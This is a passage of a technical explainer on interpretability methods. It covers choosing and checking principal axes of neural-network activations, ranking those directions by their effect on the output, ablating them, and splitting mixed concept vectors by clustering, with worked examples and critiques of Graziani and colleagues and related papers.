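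Honeine gives a reason to keep the mean, which is that the distance of the data from the origin can be informative, and describes whether to centre as an open question in pattern recognition. Centring helps find how inputs differ, but it removes what they have in common, which may be what the analyst is looking for. *Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, describes a software bug of this kind. The software computed a direction for a concept by subtracting activation vectors for various baseline words from the concept's vector, then applying PCA to the differences. Because the concept vector was the same every time, the average difference was the direction wanted, and PCA subtracted it. At every layer, the leading component of what remained was identical to the leading component of the baseline words alone. This is one developer's report about one configuration, but the outcome follows necessarily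 from the algebra.

### Pooled images or separate positions

Graziani and colleagues pool each channel over the image, so each image contributes one column to Φ. Treating the channel values at each position as a separate sample instead gives 64 columns per image for a layer with an 8 by 8 grid.

Pooling over positions and sampling individual positions capture different variance. When every image has the same number of positions, the covariance over all positions is the covariance of the image averages plus the average covariance within an image. Pooling keeps only the first term. If one image has the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) at its two positions and another has (2, 2) at both, both average to (2, 2), so pooling makes them indistinguishable. With sampling by position, the first image contributes large variance along the direction in which one channel rises as the other falls.

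Pooling suits properties that vary from image to image, such as scene type. Sampling each position separately suits local properties such as edges and small object parts, which may occur somewhere in nearly every image. Pooling also dilutes small patterns, since a pattern that occupies one position in 64 contributes only a sixty-fourth of its local activation to the average. Sampling by position gives large, uniform backgrounds more influence, because a sky that fills half the picture supplies half of that image's samples.

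Pooling discards position, but an analyst can still locate a direction in an image afterwards. Graziani and colleagues multiply each channel's map by the matching component of the direction and add up the results. The average of the combined map equals the pooled vector's projection onto the direction, so the map shows which parts of the image contributed to the projection.

### Which tokens to include

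In a transformer, the equivalent of a position is a token, the word or word fragment that each vector represents. For each text, an analyst can use every token's vector, only the last token's vector, or the average of its token vectors. The last two options give one vector per text and suit questions about whole texts. Using every token gives many more vectors, but a few unusual ones can determine the leading axis.

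*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves how a single very long activation vector can dominate the SVD of a layer's activations. In the middle layers of many language models, the first token of a text has an enormous activation vector that hardly depends on the input. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. The first vector's direction accounts for at least M of the total, M + R. The leading singular vector is the direction that accounts for the most, so its share is at least M/(M + R). In a text of 1,000 tokens where the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 10,000/10,999, or about 91 percent, whatever the other 999 tokens contain.

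The theorem is about uncentred activations, but centring them hardly helps. If one token in a thousand has an extreme activation, it contributes only a thousandth of its vector to the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves it almost as extreme as before. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component of centred activations from the middle layers of ten language models explained between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance.

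Leaving out the first token works in some models but not others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the first component's share from 97 percent to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share remained at 99.7 percent, so extreme vectors must also occur elsewhere in the text. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, as well as at the start. Checking the lengths of the vectors is therefore safer than assuming that dropping the first token removed all the extreme ones.

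Which tokens count as unwanted depends on the purpose. *OffQ* (2026) is about quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Extreme values make this difficult, so the paper applies PCA to the extreme tokens alone to find their direction. Including all tokens moved the leading eigenvector away from that direction, because the activation vectors had been scaled to a common length and the many ordinary tokens outweighed the few extreme ones. How an analyst selects and scales tokens can therefore change a layer's leading axes considerably.

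The choice of inputs has a similar effect in image models. Graziani and colleagues ran their procedure on only ten breeds of dog to make a finer comparison. In a broad collection of photographs, the difference between a dog and a van can contribute to the leading axes, but when every photograph shows a dog, the variance comes from things like ears, fur and backgrounds.

### Rescaling the neurons

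A neuron with large activations has more influence on the axes than one with small activations, even if the difference in scale means nothing. Suppose we triple neuron B's activations in the four-photograph example and divide its outgoing weights by three, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The covariance matrix becomes [[5, 12], [12, 45]]. The leading principal component turns from 45 degrees to about 74.5, and its share of the variance rises from 90 to about 97 percent.

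The new axis is a different mixture of the two neurons, not just the old axis expressed on the new scale. Tripling the second component of (1, 1) would give (1, 3), which is at about 71.6 degrees. The mixture changed because PCA minimises squared error, and the rescaling gave errors in neuron B more weight.

One response is to divide each neuron's centred activations by their standard deviation, so that every neuron has a variance of 1. In the example, this returns the axis to 45 degrees, where it accounts for 90 percent of the variance, whatever scale neuron B started on. But it also gives neurons that barely respond to anything as much weight as neurons that vary strongly, which may amplify trivial fluctuations. Neurons that never vary must be left out because their standard deviation is zero.

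Large values can also be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied dimensions in the last layers of language models that have extreme values for most inputs. It traced them to a simple heuristic of predicting frequent words, which the other dimensions can counteract when the context calls for other words. Standardising these dimensions reduces their influence on the axes, even though their large values are part of how the model works.

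Standardising suits layers where the neuron axes are privileged, since it treats each neuron as a separate quantity. It makes less sense in a transformer's residual stream, where later weights can absorb a rotation. In ordinary PCA, if we rotate all the activation vectors by a matrix Q, the covariance matrix C becomes QCQᵀ and each axis uᵢ becomes Quᵢ, so the axes keep the same directions relative to the data. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation breaks this relationship, because the result depends on the choice of coordinates. An analyst who mainly wants to limit the effect of a few very long vectors can instead divide each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change.

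### Samples, memory and speed

In the interview with AIhub, Graziani describes applying SVD to a layer's response to the entire training dataset. But in the published experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Graziani and colleagues kept one training image in ten to limit memory use. The workshop version kept one in a hundred. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so these samples give roughly 128,000 and 12,800 activation vectors for a layer with 2,048 channels.

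Some of the memory problem is avoidable. The full decomposition includes an N-by-N matrix V, which for 128,000 images would take about 65 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Only the first d columns of V affect the product, and the axes are in U. Most libraries have an option, often called a thin or economy SVD, that leaves out the other columns of V.

The covariance route needs even less memory. We process the dataset in batches, keeping only a running sum of the activation vectors φ and a running sum of the matrices φφᵀ. At the end we divide both sums by N, which turns the first into the mean μ, and subtract μμᵀ from the second to get C. This is the same identity from Honeine, and it lets us compute C in a single pass over the data. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, C takes about 134 megabytes at eight bytes per number, however many inputs there are. Storing the activations of five million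 tokens would take about 82 gigabytes, even at four bytes per number.

Kim and You advise against computing the covariance matrix in high dimensions because they consider it impractical, and they give its size for 50,000 dimensions as 18.6 gigabytes. Their advice makes sense when there are few data points and each has very many dimensions. But a layer usually has a few thousand dimensions and an almost unlimited supply of inputs, so its covariance matrix is much smaller than the full set of activations.

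The covariance method loses some numerical precision. If the mean is much larger than the spread, subtracting μμᵀ involves subtracting nearly equal large numbers, and the rounding errors can be larger than the result. Updating the mean and the squared deviations together after each batch avoids this. Squaring the data also makes very small singular values harder to calculate accurately, so direct SVD is better if the least variable directions matter.

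Randomised algorithms save time when an analyst needs only the first k directions. A typical version works as follows:

1. Multiply X by a random matrix with slightly more than k columns. Each column of the result is a random mixture of activation vectors, and such mixtures tend to lie mostly along the high-variance directions.
2. Find a set of orthogonal directions Q that spans these mixtures.
3. Compute QᵀX, a much smaller matrix, and apply ordinary SVD to it.
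4. Multiply the resulting axes by Q to return them to the original space.

This method works best when the variances fall off quickly after the first k. When they fall off slowly, repeated multiplication by XXᵀ before step 2 magnifies the differences between them. The method only factors the chosen matrix faster, so it can't correct for a poor sample.

### How many directions to keep

Graziani and colleagues score all d singular vectors by output sensitivity and take the top few for each class, so they don't have to use variance to decide how many directions to keep. An analyst who wants a compact description of a layer, or who can't examine thousands of axes, needs some rule for keeping fewer than d vectors.

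The most common rule is to keep enough directions to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90 or 99 percent. The number of directions kept can depend heavily on the share chosen. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the variance shares in the residual stream of transformers trained on sequences from a simple random process. With one setting of the process, three directions were enough to reach 90 percent at an intermediate point in the network, but 99 percent required seven. With another setting, three were again enough for 90 percent, and four exceeded 99 percent.

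A variance threshold is almost meaningless when the first component dominates. If one direction has 99.9 percent of the variance, a 99 percent threshold keeps that direction and drops everything else. A high overall score can also hide large errors outside the first component. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders that reproduced 99.96 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. If the first component has a share w₁ of the variance and is reconstructed almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance that is missed is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the fraction missed overall. A sensible approach is to set a dominant component aside and apply the threshold to the remaining variance.

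Random matrix theory offers a less arbitrary cut-off. Even if d neurons varied independently with the same variance s², a finite sample would show some directions with more variance than others by chance. For large d and N, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the highest of these variances at about

s²(1 + √(d/N))².

For 2,048 channels and 12,800 images, d/N is 0.16 and the limit is 1.96s². So a direction could appear to have almost twice the variance of a typical neuron without reflecting any real correlation. With 128,000 images, the limit falls to about 1.27s². The rule keeps the directions above the limit.

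Real neurons have unequal variances, and their activations are often zero with occasional large values, so the formula is only a guide. We can get a more realistic limit by shuffling each neuron's activations separately among the inputs, which preserves the neuron's distribution but destroys its correlations with other neurons. We then repeat the PCA and keep the directions from the real data whose variance exceeds that of the corresponding shuffled ones. A direction below this limit may still affect the output, because the limit tests for correlation and not importance. Nor is there measurement error to remove, since a trained network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same input.

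The most direct way to test how many axes are needed is to remove the others and see how well the network performs. We replace each activation vector with its projection onto the first k axes, add the mean back, run the remaining layers and measure the accuracy. Repeating this for different values of k shows the smallest k that keeps accuracy within a chosen margin of the original. The measurement should use held-out inputs, since the axes fit the inputs used to compute them slightly too well.

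This test takes the later layers into account, but it has other problems. Projection can produce negative activations after a ReLU, which the next layer never received in training, so some of the lost accuracy may come from unfamiliar values instead of missing information. The test also adds directions in order of variance. If the twentieth direction matters and the ten before it don't, a cutoff chosen from the curve will include all twenty. In a convolutional layer, the test has to apply the projection at every position, and axes computed from pooled vectors may miss local variation that the next layer needs.

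### Directions that change with the sample

The same procedure may produce different axes from different samples of images, especially for directions with nearly equal variance. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, the variance is the same in every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors, so any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane is equally good. If they are almost equal, small differences between samples determine which axes the procedure produces.

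The two-dimensional case shows how large the effect can be. Let the true variances along two axes be λ₁ and λ₂, and suppose that a sample happens to show a small covariance ε between them. The sample's axes turn by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε/(λ₁ − λ₂).

An error of ε = 0.5 turns the axes by less than 4 degrees when the variances are 9 and 1, but by 34 degrees when they are 5.2 and 4.8. In the second case, a direction that an analyst labelled in one sample has no close counterpart in the next.

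More data help, but slowly. If the positions on the two axes are independent, the typical size of ε is √(λ₁λ₂/N). Keeping the typical turn below about 6 degrees takes around 9,000 independent samples when λ₂ is 10 percent smaller than λ₁, and nearly a million when it is 1 percent smaller. A basis computed from one image in a hundred could therefore have reliable leading axes but quite unreliable later ones, because many of the later directions may have similar variances.

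Two unstable axes can still span a stable plane if their variances are well separated from all the others. The data then support a claim about the plane but give no reason to prefer one pair of axes within it, so an analyst who wants to name individual directions needs another criterion, such as output sensitivity or clustering.

A split-half check shows which directions are safe to interpret:

1. Divide the inputs at random into two halves. Keep all positions from one image, or all tokens from one document, in the same half, because they resemble each other and would make the halves look more alike than they are.
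2. Compute the axes separately in each half, with the same pooling, centring and scaling.
3. For each axis from the first half, find the axis from the second with the largest absolute cosine similarity. The absolute value is necessary because the signs are arbitrary, and searching all the axes allows for two that have swapped places in the order.
4. Where several neighbouring axes match poorly, compare the subspaces they span. For two sets of k axes, add up the squared cosines of every pair and divide by k. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for random ones.
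5. Repeat with a few different splits.

There is no universal threshold for an acceptable cosine, but it can be read as the angle between the two axes. A cosine of 0.95 means they are 18 degrees apart, and 0.5 means 60 degrees. In a layer with 2,048 channels, 0.5 is far above chance, yet three quarters of the second axis's squared length is perpendicular to the first. In the software bug where PCA had subtracted the intended concept, bamdad measured split-half similarities of about 0.1 to 0.4 for the faulty direction, a sign that something was wrong before anyone tried to interpret the vector. The simple difference of means scored about 0.98 on the same data.

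The split-half check slightly understates how reproducible the axes are, because each half has only half the data. More importantly, it overstates how well they would hold up on other inputs, because both halves come from the same collection. An axis that reflects how the collection was assembled will pass easily. So will the direction of a language model's very large first-token vectors, which is highly reproducible. Recomputing the axes from a different collection is a harder test, and it is worth doing for any direction that an analyst intends to present as a property of the network.

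## Ranking directions by their effect on the output

Variance alone doesn't show which axes the later layers use, so Graziani and colleagues reorder the singular vectors by how sensitive the network's output is to each one. They estimate this sensitivity from gradients, then check the ranking by removing the top concepts and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

### Multiplying gradients by activations

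The gradient of the output with respect to an activation vector φ has one number per neuron, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that neuron's activation rises and the others stay fixed. We can write it as ∇ψ(φ), since ψ is the part of the network after the layer. Standard software computes it in one backward pass. For a network with a single output, the ranking works as follows:

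1. Rotate each input's gradient into the new basis. Entry i of Uᵀ∇ψ(φ) is the slope of the output along the axis uᵢ.
2. Rotate the activation vector in the same way, which gives its position uᵢᵀφ on each axis.
3. Multiply the slope by the position, axis by axis.
4. Average the products over all inputs.

Concept activation vectors used only the slope of the output along an axis. Graziani and colleagues also include the input's position, meaning its activation along that axis, because the slope can be steep where the activation is tiny, or almost zero where the activation is large.

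For any one input, the products for all the axes add up to the same total in every orthogonal basis, because rotating two vectors together preserves their dot product. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) prove this for a wider family of scores in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. Changing the basis redistributes the credit among the axes without changing the total. If the output is a weighted sum of the activations, the total equals the output.

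### A test on the four photographs

The four activation vectors from the previous section were (12, 6), (6, 0), (10, 2) and (8, 4), with mean μ = (9, 3). Suppose the output is neuron A's activation minus neuron B's, so the four outputs are 6, 6, 8 and 4. The gradient is w = (1, −1) for every photograph.

The sum axis, (1, 1)/√2, has 90 percent of the variance. Moving along it raises A and B equally, so the slope and the score are both zero. The difference axis, (1, −1)/√2, has a slope of √2 and an average position of 6/√2, so its score is 6. The score correctly ranks the difference axis above the sum axis, while variance ranks them the other way around.

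It does so for a questionable reason, however. When the output is linear, the slope uᵀw is the same for every input, and the average score is

(uᵀw)(uᵀμ).

This formula depends on the mean activation but not on how the activations vary. Suppose we add 6 to all of neuron B's activations and add 6 to the output to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the mean is now (9, 9), which is perpendicular to the difference axis, and both axes score zero. If we add 12 instead, the difference axis scores −6 and ranks last.

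Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed the same problem with pixels. They trained a digit classifier on pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for values from −1 to 0, changing only the biases in its first layer. The two networks made identical predictions and had identical gradients, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps of which pixels mattered.

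Centring the activations first doesn't solve this. It makes the average position on every axis zero, so every axis scores zero when the output is linear. When the output is curved, the score becomes the covariance between slope and position. This measures how the output bends along the axis, so it can be small even when the output depends strongly and almost linearly on position.

We can avoid both problems by centring, squaring the products before averaging them, and taking the square root at the end:

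rᵢ = √(average of [(uᵢᵀ∇ψ(φ)) (uᵢᵀ(φ − μ))]²).

This root-mean-square contribution can't cancel out, and adding a constant to a neuron doesn't change it as long as the next layer compensates. For a linear output, it equals |uᵢᵀw|√λᵢ, the size of the slope times the standard deviation along the axis. The sum axis scores 0 and the difference axis about 1.41. If the axes are principal components, the squares of these scores add up to the variance of the output, which is 2 for the four photographs. The score doesn't show whether a direction raises or lowers the output, so an analyst has to check that separately.

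Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, proposes a similar rule for language models: a direction's importance is its variance times its sensitivity. If sensitivity is defined as the squared slope, this product equals rᵢ² for a linear output. Salfati added a little noise along each principal axis in the language model GPT-2 and found that its predictions were about equally sensitive to all 768 axes. He concludes that importance is spread broadly. This application of the rule is less convincing, because if sensitivity is uniform, his formula makes importance as concentrated as variance.

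Chormai and colleagues search for the directions with the highest scores instead of scoring PCA axes. If c is the gradient, or a related measure of how the model responds to each activation φ, their directions are the leading eigenvectors of the average of φcᵀ + cφᵀ. This method also depends on the mean activation. For the four photographs, the best direction bisects the angle between the mean activation and w. It scores about 9.7, more than the average output of 6, while the perpendicular direction scores −3.7.

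The method still did well in experiments. These kept one direction per class, traced its contribution back to the image and removed image patches from the most to the least relevant. If the direction has captured what the network uses, the class score should fall quickly, which gives a lower, better value on the measure used. For one version of the VGG16 classifier, the method's direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.67 for the most relevant single channel, 7.92 for uncentred PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. The method scored best in all six combinations of model and attribution method, although in one of them the margins were smaller than the error bars. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, the leading PCA axis did worse than a random direction (6.64 against 5.46).

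### Comparing one class with the others

A classifier has an output for each class, so the ranking has to be specific to a class. Graziani and colleagues take the gradient of the predicted probability of class k and average the products over the images of that class, which gives gₖ for each axis. They also calculate the mean gₖ⁻ and standard deviation σₖ⁻ over the images of all other classes. The axis's score is

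zₖ = (gₖ − gₖ⁻)/σₖ⁻.

The method keeps the M axes with the highest scores, and M is often 1. If an axis has an average product of 0.3 for zebras and an average of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 for everything else, it scores 2 for "zebra". An axis that contributes equally to every class scores zero, even if its effect is large.

Dividing by the standard deviation can undermine the purpose of the ranking. Suppose the class output is linear and we use that same output for all images. Then gₖ − gₖ⁻ is the slope times the difference between the average positions of the class and the rest, which removes the dependence on the overall mean. But σₖ⁻ is the absolute slope times the standard deviation of the positions, so the division cancels the slope except for its sign. An axis with a slope of 0.01 can therefore score as high as one with a slope of 1. The score then measures how well an axis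 separates the class from the rest and hardly reflects how sensitive the output is to that axis.

In a real network, slopes vary from image to image, so they don't cancel completely. Judging by their notation, Graziani and colleagues also appear to score each of the other images on a different class's output, which would make both cancellations inexact. To measure the size of the effect, an analyst can use the same output for every image and rank the axes by gₖ − gₖ⁻ without dividing.

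For convolutional layers, Graziani and colleagues multiply activations by gradients channel by channel, pool the products over the image and then rotate them. Rotating the activations and gradients before multiplying them would give a different result. For the four photographs, the neuron-by-neuron products average (9, −3), which gives 4.24 on the sum axis and 8.49 on the difference axis. The sum axis has no effect on the output, yet it gets half the score of the difference axis, which accounts for the whole effect. Reversing an axis also reverses its score in this version, so the ranking is unaffected by the arbitrary signs of the axes only if the rotation comes first. A convolutional version that preserves the original formula would rotate the activations and gradients at every position, multiply them, and then average the products.

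Taking the gradient of the probability also gives most weight to images that the network classifies with low confidence. The slope of a probability p with respect to the class's own raw score, or logit, is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids this imbalance.

### What happens when the top concepts are removed

Graziani and colleagues tested their ranking on Inception v3 in two ways, first by hiding parts of the input. For each concept, they mapped where it was active in the image and covered the pixels above the map's 80th percentile. Covering one concept reduced prediction accuracy by at least 80 percent for nearly 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and covering five did so for 962. In a separate analysis of dog breeds, covering one concept was enough for beagles and golden retrievers, but border terriers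 took four.

These results are hard to interpret because each concept covers about a fifth of the picture. Five concepts that don't overlap would hide all of it, and any classifier would fail. The results should be compared with those from covering equally large areas chosen at random, but Graziani and colleagues don't report that comparison for this test. They acknowledge that covered images look unlike anything in the training data, and that this alone could change the predictions.

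They therefore also removed concepts inside the layer by zeroing the weights for the channels with the largest components in the concept vector. As a control, they zeroed random weights.

| | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on 1,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.920 | 0.762 |
| Top five concepts removed | 0.785 | 0.676 |
| Random weights removed | 0.89 | 0.734 |

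Removing the concepts lowered accuracy on the validation images by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for random weights. The choice of 1,000 images can't explain a gap this large, so the concept vectors identify channels that matter more than average.

Zeroing a channel's weights doesn't isolate the effect of a direction, because it removes everything the channel carries, including its part in other concepts, while the remaining channels still carry some of the direction. Random channels are also an easy comparison. Singular vectors favour channels with large activations, and removing those would probably do more damage than average whatever concept they belonged to. The description of the procedure is also inconsistent. For the class "lionfish", Graziani and colleagues zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights (10 percent), but a cut-off at the 80th percentile should remove about 410.

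### Removing a direction instead of neurons

Projection ablation tests the direction itself. If u has length one, we replace each activation vector φ with

φ′ = φ − u(uᵀ(φ − μ)).

This sets the position along u to its average and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. For the four photographs, removing the difference axis makes every output 6, so the outputs no longer distinguish the photographs. Removing the sum axis changes no output, even though that axis accounts for 90 percent of the variance.

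To remove several orthogonal directions, we put them in the columns of a matrix U_M and subtract U_M U_Mᵀ(φ − μ) from φ. Overlapping concept vectors must first be converted into an orthonormal set that spans the same space, or the formula will remove their shared part more than once. Removing any high-variance direction changes the activations a lot, so a sensible control is to remove directions with similar variance but low scores.

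Without μ, the formula sets the position to zero instead of its average. Removing the difference axis this way makes every output 0, an average fall of 6, which equals the axis's gradient-times-activation score. For a linear output, this score therefore predicts the effect of removing a direction together with its mean. The root-mean-square score predicts how much of the output's variation disappears when the mean is kept.

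The difference can be drastic in language models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) discusses coordinates with enormous, nearly constant values for every token. Earlier researchers found that setting these coordinates to zero destroys a model, because it relies on the constant part. Quemy kept the mean and removed only the variation around it, and this did no harm.

Projection ablation uses the same vector to measure how strongly a direction is present and to change it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that these tasks generally need different vectors. If z is a measurement of the concept, they estimate the direction in which the activations change along with it as

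s = cov(φ, z)/var(z).

For a principal component, z is uᵀφ, and the formula gives Cu/λ, which equals u. The same vector can therefore both measure the component and show how the activations tend to change with it. This isn't guaranteed for vectors found by clustering. For neuron A in the example, the formula gives (5, 4)/5, or (1, 0.8), because B tends to rise by 0.8 when A rises by 1. Changing A alone therefore produces combinations that the later layers rarely receive, which is another problem with zeroing single channels.

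Doumanoglou and colleagues test the influence of a direction s by moving activations along it, measuring how much a class's probability changes, and comparing that with the change from random directions. This way, they don't have to assume that the slope at one point holds over a larger move.

### A benchmark on criminal records

Graziani and colleagues also applied their method to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records and demographic details used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network on it and traced three concept vectors back to the input features. Age, the number of prior arrests and the length of previous detentions had high weights in these vectors.

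They then scored the resulting feature rankings on a public benchmark. PGI measures how much the prediction changes when the benchmark perturbs the features that a method ranks as important, so higher is better. PGU measures the change from perturbing the unimportant ones, so lower is better. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction; SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of features; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input.

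| Method | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.324 | 0.106 |
| SHAP | 0.274 | 0.194 |
| Concept vectors | 0.268 | 0.0026 |
| Gradient times input | 0.254 | 0.216 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| Plain gradient | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| LIME | 0.232 | 0.247 |

Graziani and colleagues say their method outperforms LIME and the gradient-based approaches. This is true on PGU, but on PGI SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, does clearly better than theirs, and SHAP does slightly better.

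The PGU figure for concept vectors needs checking because PGI and PGU add up to only 0.27, compared with between 0.43 and 0.48 for the other six methods. Graziani and colleagues calculated their own scores and copied the rest from the benchmark's online leaderboard, so the settings may have differed. The benchmark tests rankings of input features, so it gives only indirect evidence about the ranking of directions inside a layer.

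### Newer rankings by gradient and causal effect

A gradient describes the output only near the current activation. Suppose the output equals the position on an axis up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. For an input at position 3, the slope is zero, so the slope times the position is also zero, even though the axis produced the whole output. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope over the path from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1. Starting the path at μ removes the dependence on an arbitrary zero.

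In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use integrated gradients because they find that activation times gradient fluctuates too much when calculated at a single point. They compute each channel's contribution to the top class in ResNet-50, then use a sparse autoencoder to decompose the contributions into recurring patterns. Contributions can be negative, which reveals channels that are highly active but lower the output. Graziani and colleagues rank directions of this kind last.

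Melander and colleagues also ran a more informative removal test, which shows whether the damage is specific to one class. They removed the channels with the most weight in the pattern most correlated with a class, then measured accuracy on that class and on others. For "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. Across classes, patterns in the contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than patterns in the activations did. The test still removes channels instead of directions.

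For language models, Quemy ranks directions by how much they change the whole distribution of predicted next tokens. Let W be the matrix that converts a final activation vector into a logit for each token, and p the resulting probabilities. A small change δ in the activation vector changes the predictions by about ½δᵀGδ on average, where

G = Wᵀ · average of [diag(p) − ppᵀ] · W,

and the change is measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The leading eigenvectors of G are the directions in which a step of fixed length has the most effect. In GPT-2, steps along the top eight moved the predictions by 6.0 nats, the unit of KL divergence, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. The directions with the most variance did even worse than the random ones.

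G measures only sensitivity, so Quemy combined it with the covariance of the activations to predict how many directions the model needs. The prediction was that about 128 directions would keep perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 15 percent of the original, but the model needed between 384 and 512. Quemy attributes the gap to rare tokens, which hardly affect an average but are badly damaged when their directions are missing. In the middle layers, a version of G that takes the remaining layers into account ranked directions no better than PCA did, because the sensitive directions vary by position and averaging blurs them. An average over all inputs, including the one Graziani and colleagues use, can hide a direction that matters greatly for a few inputs.

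*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) applies SVD to the gradients themselves, using multiple-choice questions. The paper takes the gradient of the difference between the logits for each pair of answer letters, scales every gradient to length one, stacks them in a matrix and keeps the leading 4 to 16 singular vectors. These span the directions that most affect the choice of letter. A random direction within this space changed the output about as much overall as the steering vector's projection onto the space, but produced a much weaker steering effect. Knowing that the output is sensitive to a direction therefore doesn't establish how that direction changes it.

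Gradients can supply a basis where activations don't vary. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies the different images that an image generator produces from one prompt. The prompt's representation is the same for every image, so the method computes gradients that show how the representation would have to change to turn one image into another. It does this for 10,000 pairs and applies PCA or a sparse autoencoder to the gradients. On artificial images of shapes with known attributes, PCA recovered about 94 to 97 percent of the correct subspace.

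Gradients only approximate the effect of intervening on the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes using them to screen many candidates quickly before testing a few with slower interventions. Another method takes more compute and learns the selection from interventions, as in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding where language models represent particular variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes this technique as learning a mask that selects the few directions in a basis that best match the variable.

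On MIB, masks over PCA axes did no better than masks over individual neurons. The most successful method learned new directions, using a description of the variable as supervision. Even a ranking based on causal effects is limited to the existing axes, so if the relevant property lies between two principal components, neither will isolate it.

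## Splitting directions that mix several concepts

A direction that strongly affects a class's score can still mix several concepts. In Inception v3, the top-ranked singular vector that Graziani and colleagues found for the class "police van" responded to tyres, the graphics on the vans, and the chests and paws of dogs. The top vectors for two other classes were less mixed. The one for "bubble" responded to glossy reflections, and the one for "zebra" responded to stripes, including the lines of text on a restaurant menu.

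Graziani and colleagues attribute the police van mixture to superposition. This is plausible, since researchers had already found neurons that respond to both cars and animals. But singular value decomposition can also mix concepts that a layer has enough dimensions to separate. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents van graphics along (1, 0) and dog fur along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. If the strengths of the two concepts vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is

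[[1.25, 0.43], [0.43, 0.75]].

The decomposition's leading axis has a variance of 1.5 and lies exactly halfway between the two concept directions, so it responds equally to vans and dogs. The other axis must be perpendicular to the first, and the value along it increases with van graphics and decreases with dog fur. Neither axis matches either concept. The decomposition would find both concepts only if their directions were perpendicular and their variances differed.

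### Clustering the images at the top of an axis

To separate such mixtures, Graziani and colleagues use a procedure that O'Mahony and colleagues had developed for single neurons:

1. Project every image's activation vector onto the axis and keep the images with the highest coefficients. O'Mahony and colleagues kept 100.
2. Measure the Euclidean distances between the full activation vectors of these images. Start with each image as its own cluster and keep merging the two closest clusters until the closest remaining pair is further apart than a chosen threshold. This is hierarchical clustering, and its only purpose here is to determine the number of clusters.
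3. Run k-means with that number. It assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. Remove outliers, then drop any cluster with fewer than five images.
5. Average the activation vectors in each remaining cluster. The result, called the centroid, points in the direction of the new concept vector.

For "police van", this produced one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. Another singular vector split into three vectors, one each for babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

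The clean-up in step 4 can remove many images. For the neuron that responds to apples and sport, it left only 52 of the top 100, so the two concept vectors describe about half of what most activates the neuron.

The new vectors are no longer orthogonal. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so two centroids can be orthogonal only if they have no active channel in common, which is unlikely in a late layer. This makes projections harder to interpret. Suppose the police logo and dog fur vectors have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8. An activation vector that consists entirely of dog fur, with a strength of 10, then has a projection of 8 on the logo vector, although no logo is present. We can correct for the overlap by finding the strengths that best reproduce the activation vector together. If the concept vectors are the columns of V, those strengths are

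(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀφ,

which gives 10 for dog fur and 0 for the logo. But the strengths now depend on which other vectors are in V, whereas the projection onto one axis of an orthogonal basis doesn't change when we add another.

The sensitivity score of an axis does not carry over to the vectors it is split into. The "police van" sensitivity score applies to the singular vector as a whole. Dog pictures enter the procedure because they project strongly onto that vector, but the new vector for dog fur may have little effect on the "police van" output. An analyst should therefore compute the output sensitivity of each new vector before describing it as something the classifier uses.

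### What the threshold controls

The distance threshold determines how finely the procedure divides concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues set it to 15 for the layer Mixed_7b. For the neuron that responds to underwater pictures, any threshold between about 14 and 17 gives separate clusters for coral scenes and scuba divers, while a threshold above 17 gives a single cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may help to think of concepts as varying continuously in the latent space.

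A threshold of 15 does not mean that two clusters stay separate when their centres are more than 15 apart. The procedure uses Ward's criterion, which merges the pair of clusters that least increases the total squared distance from images to their cluster centres. In common software, the height at which two clusters merge is

D√(2nm/(n + m)),

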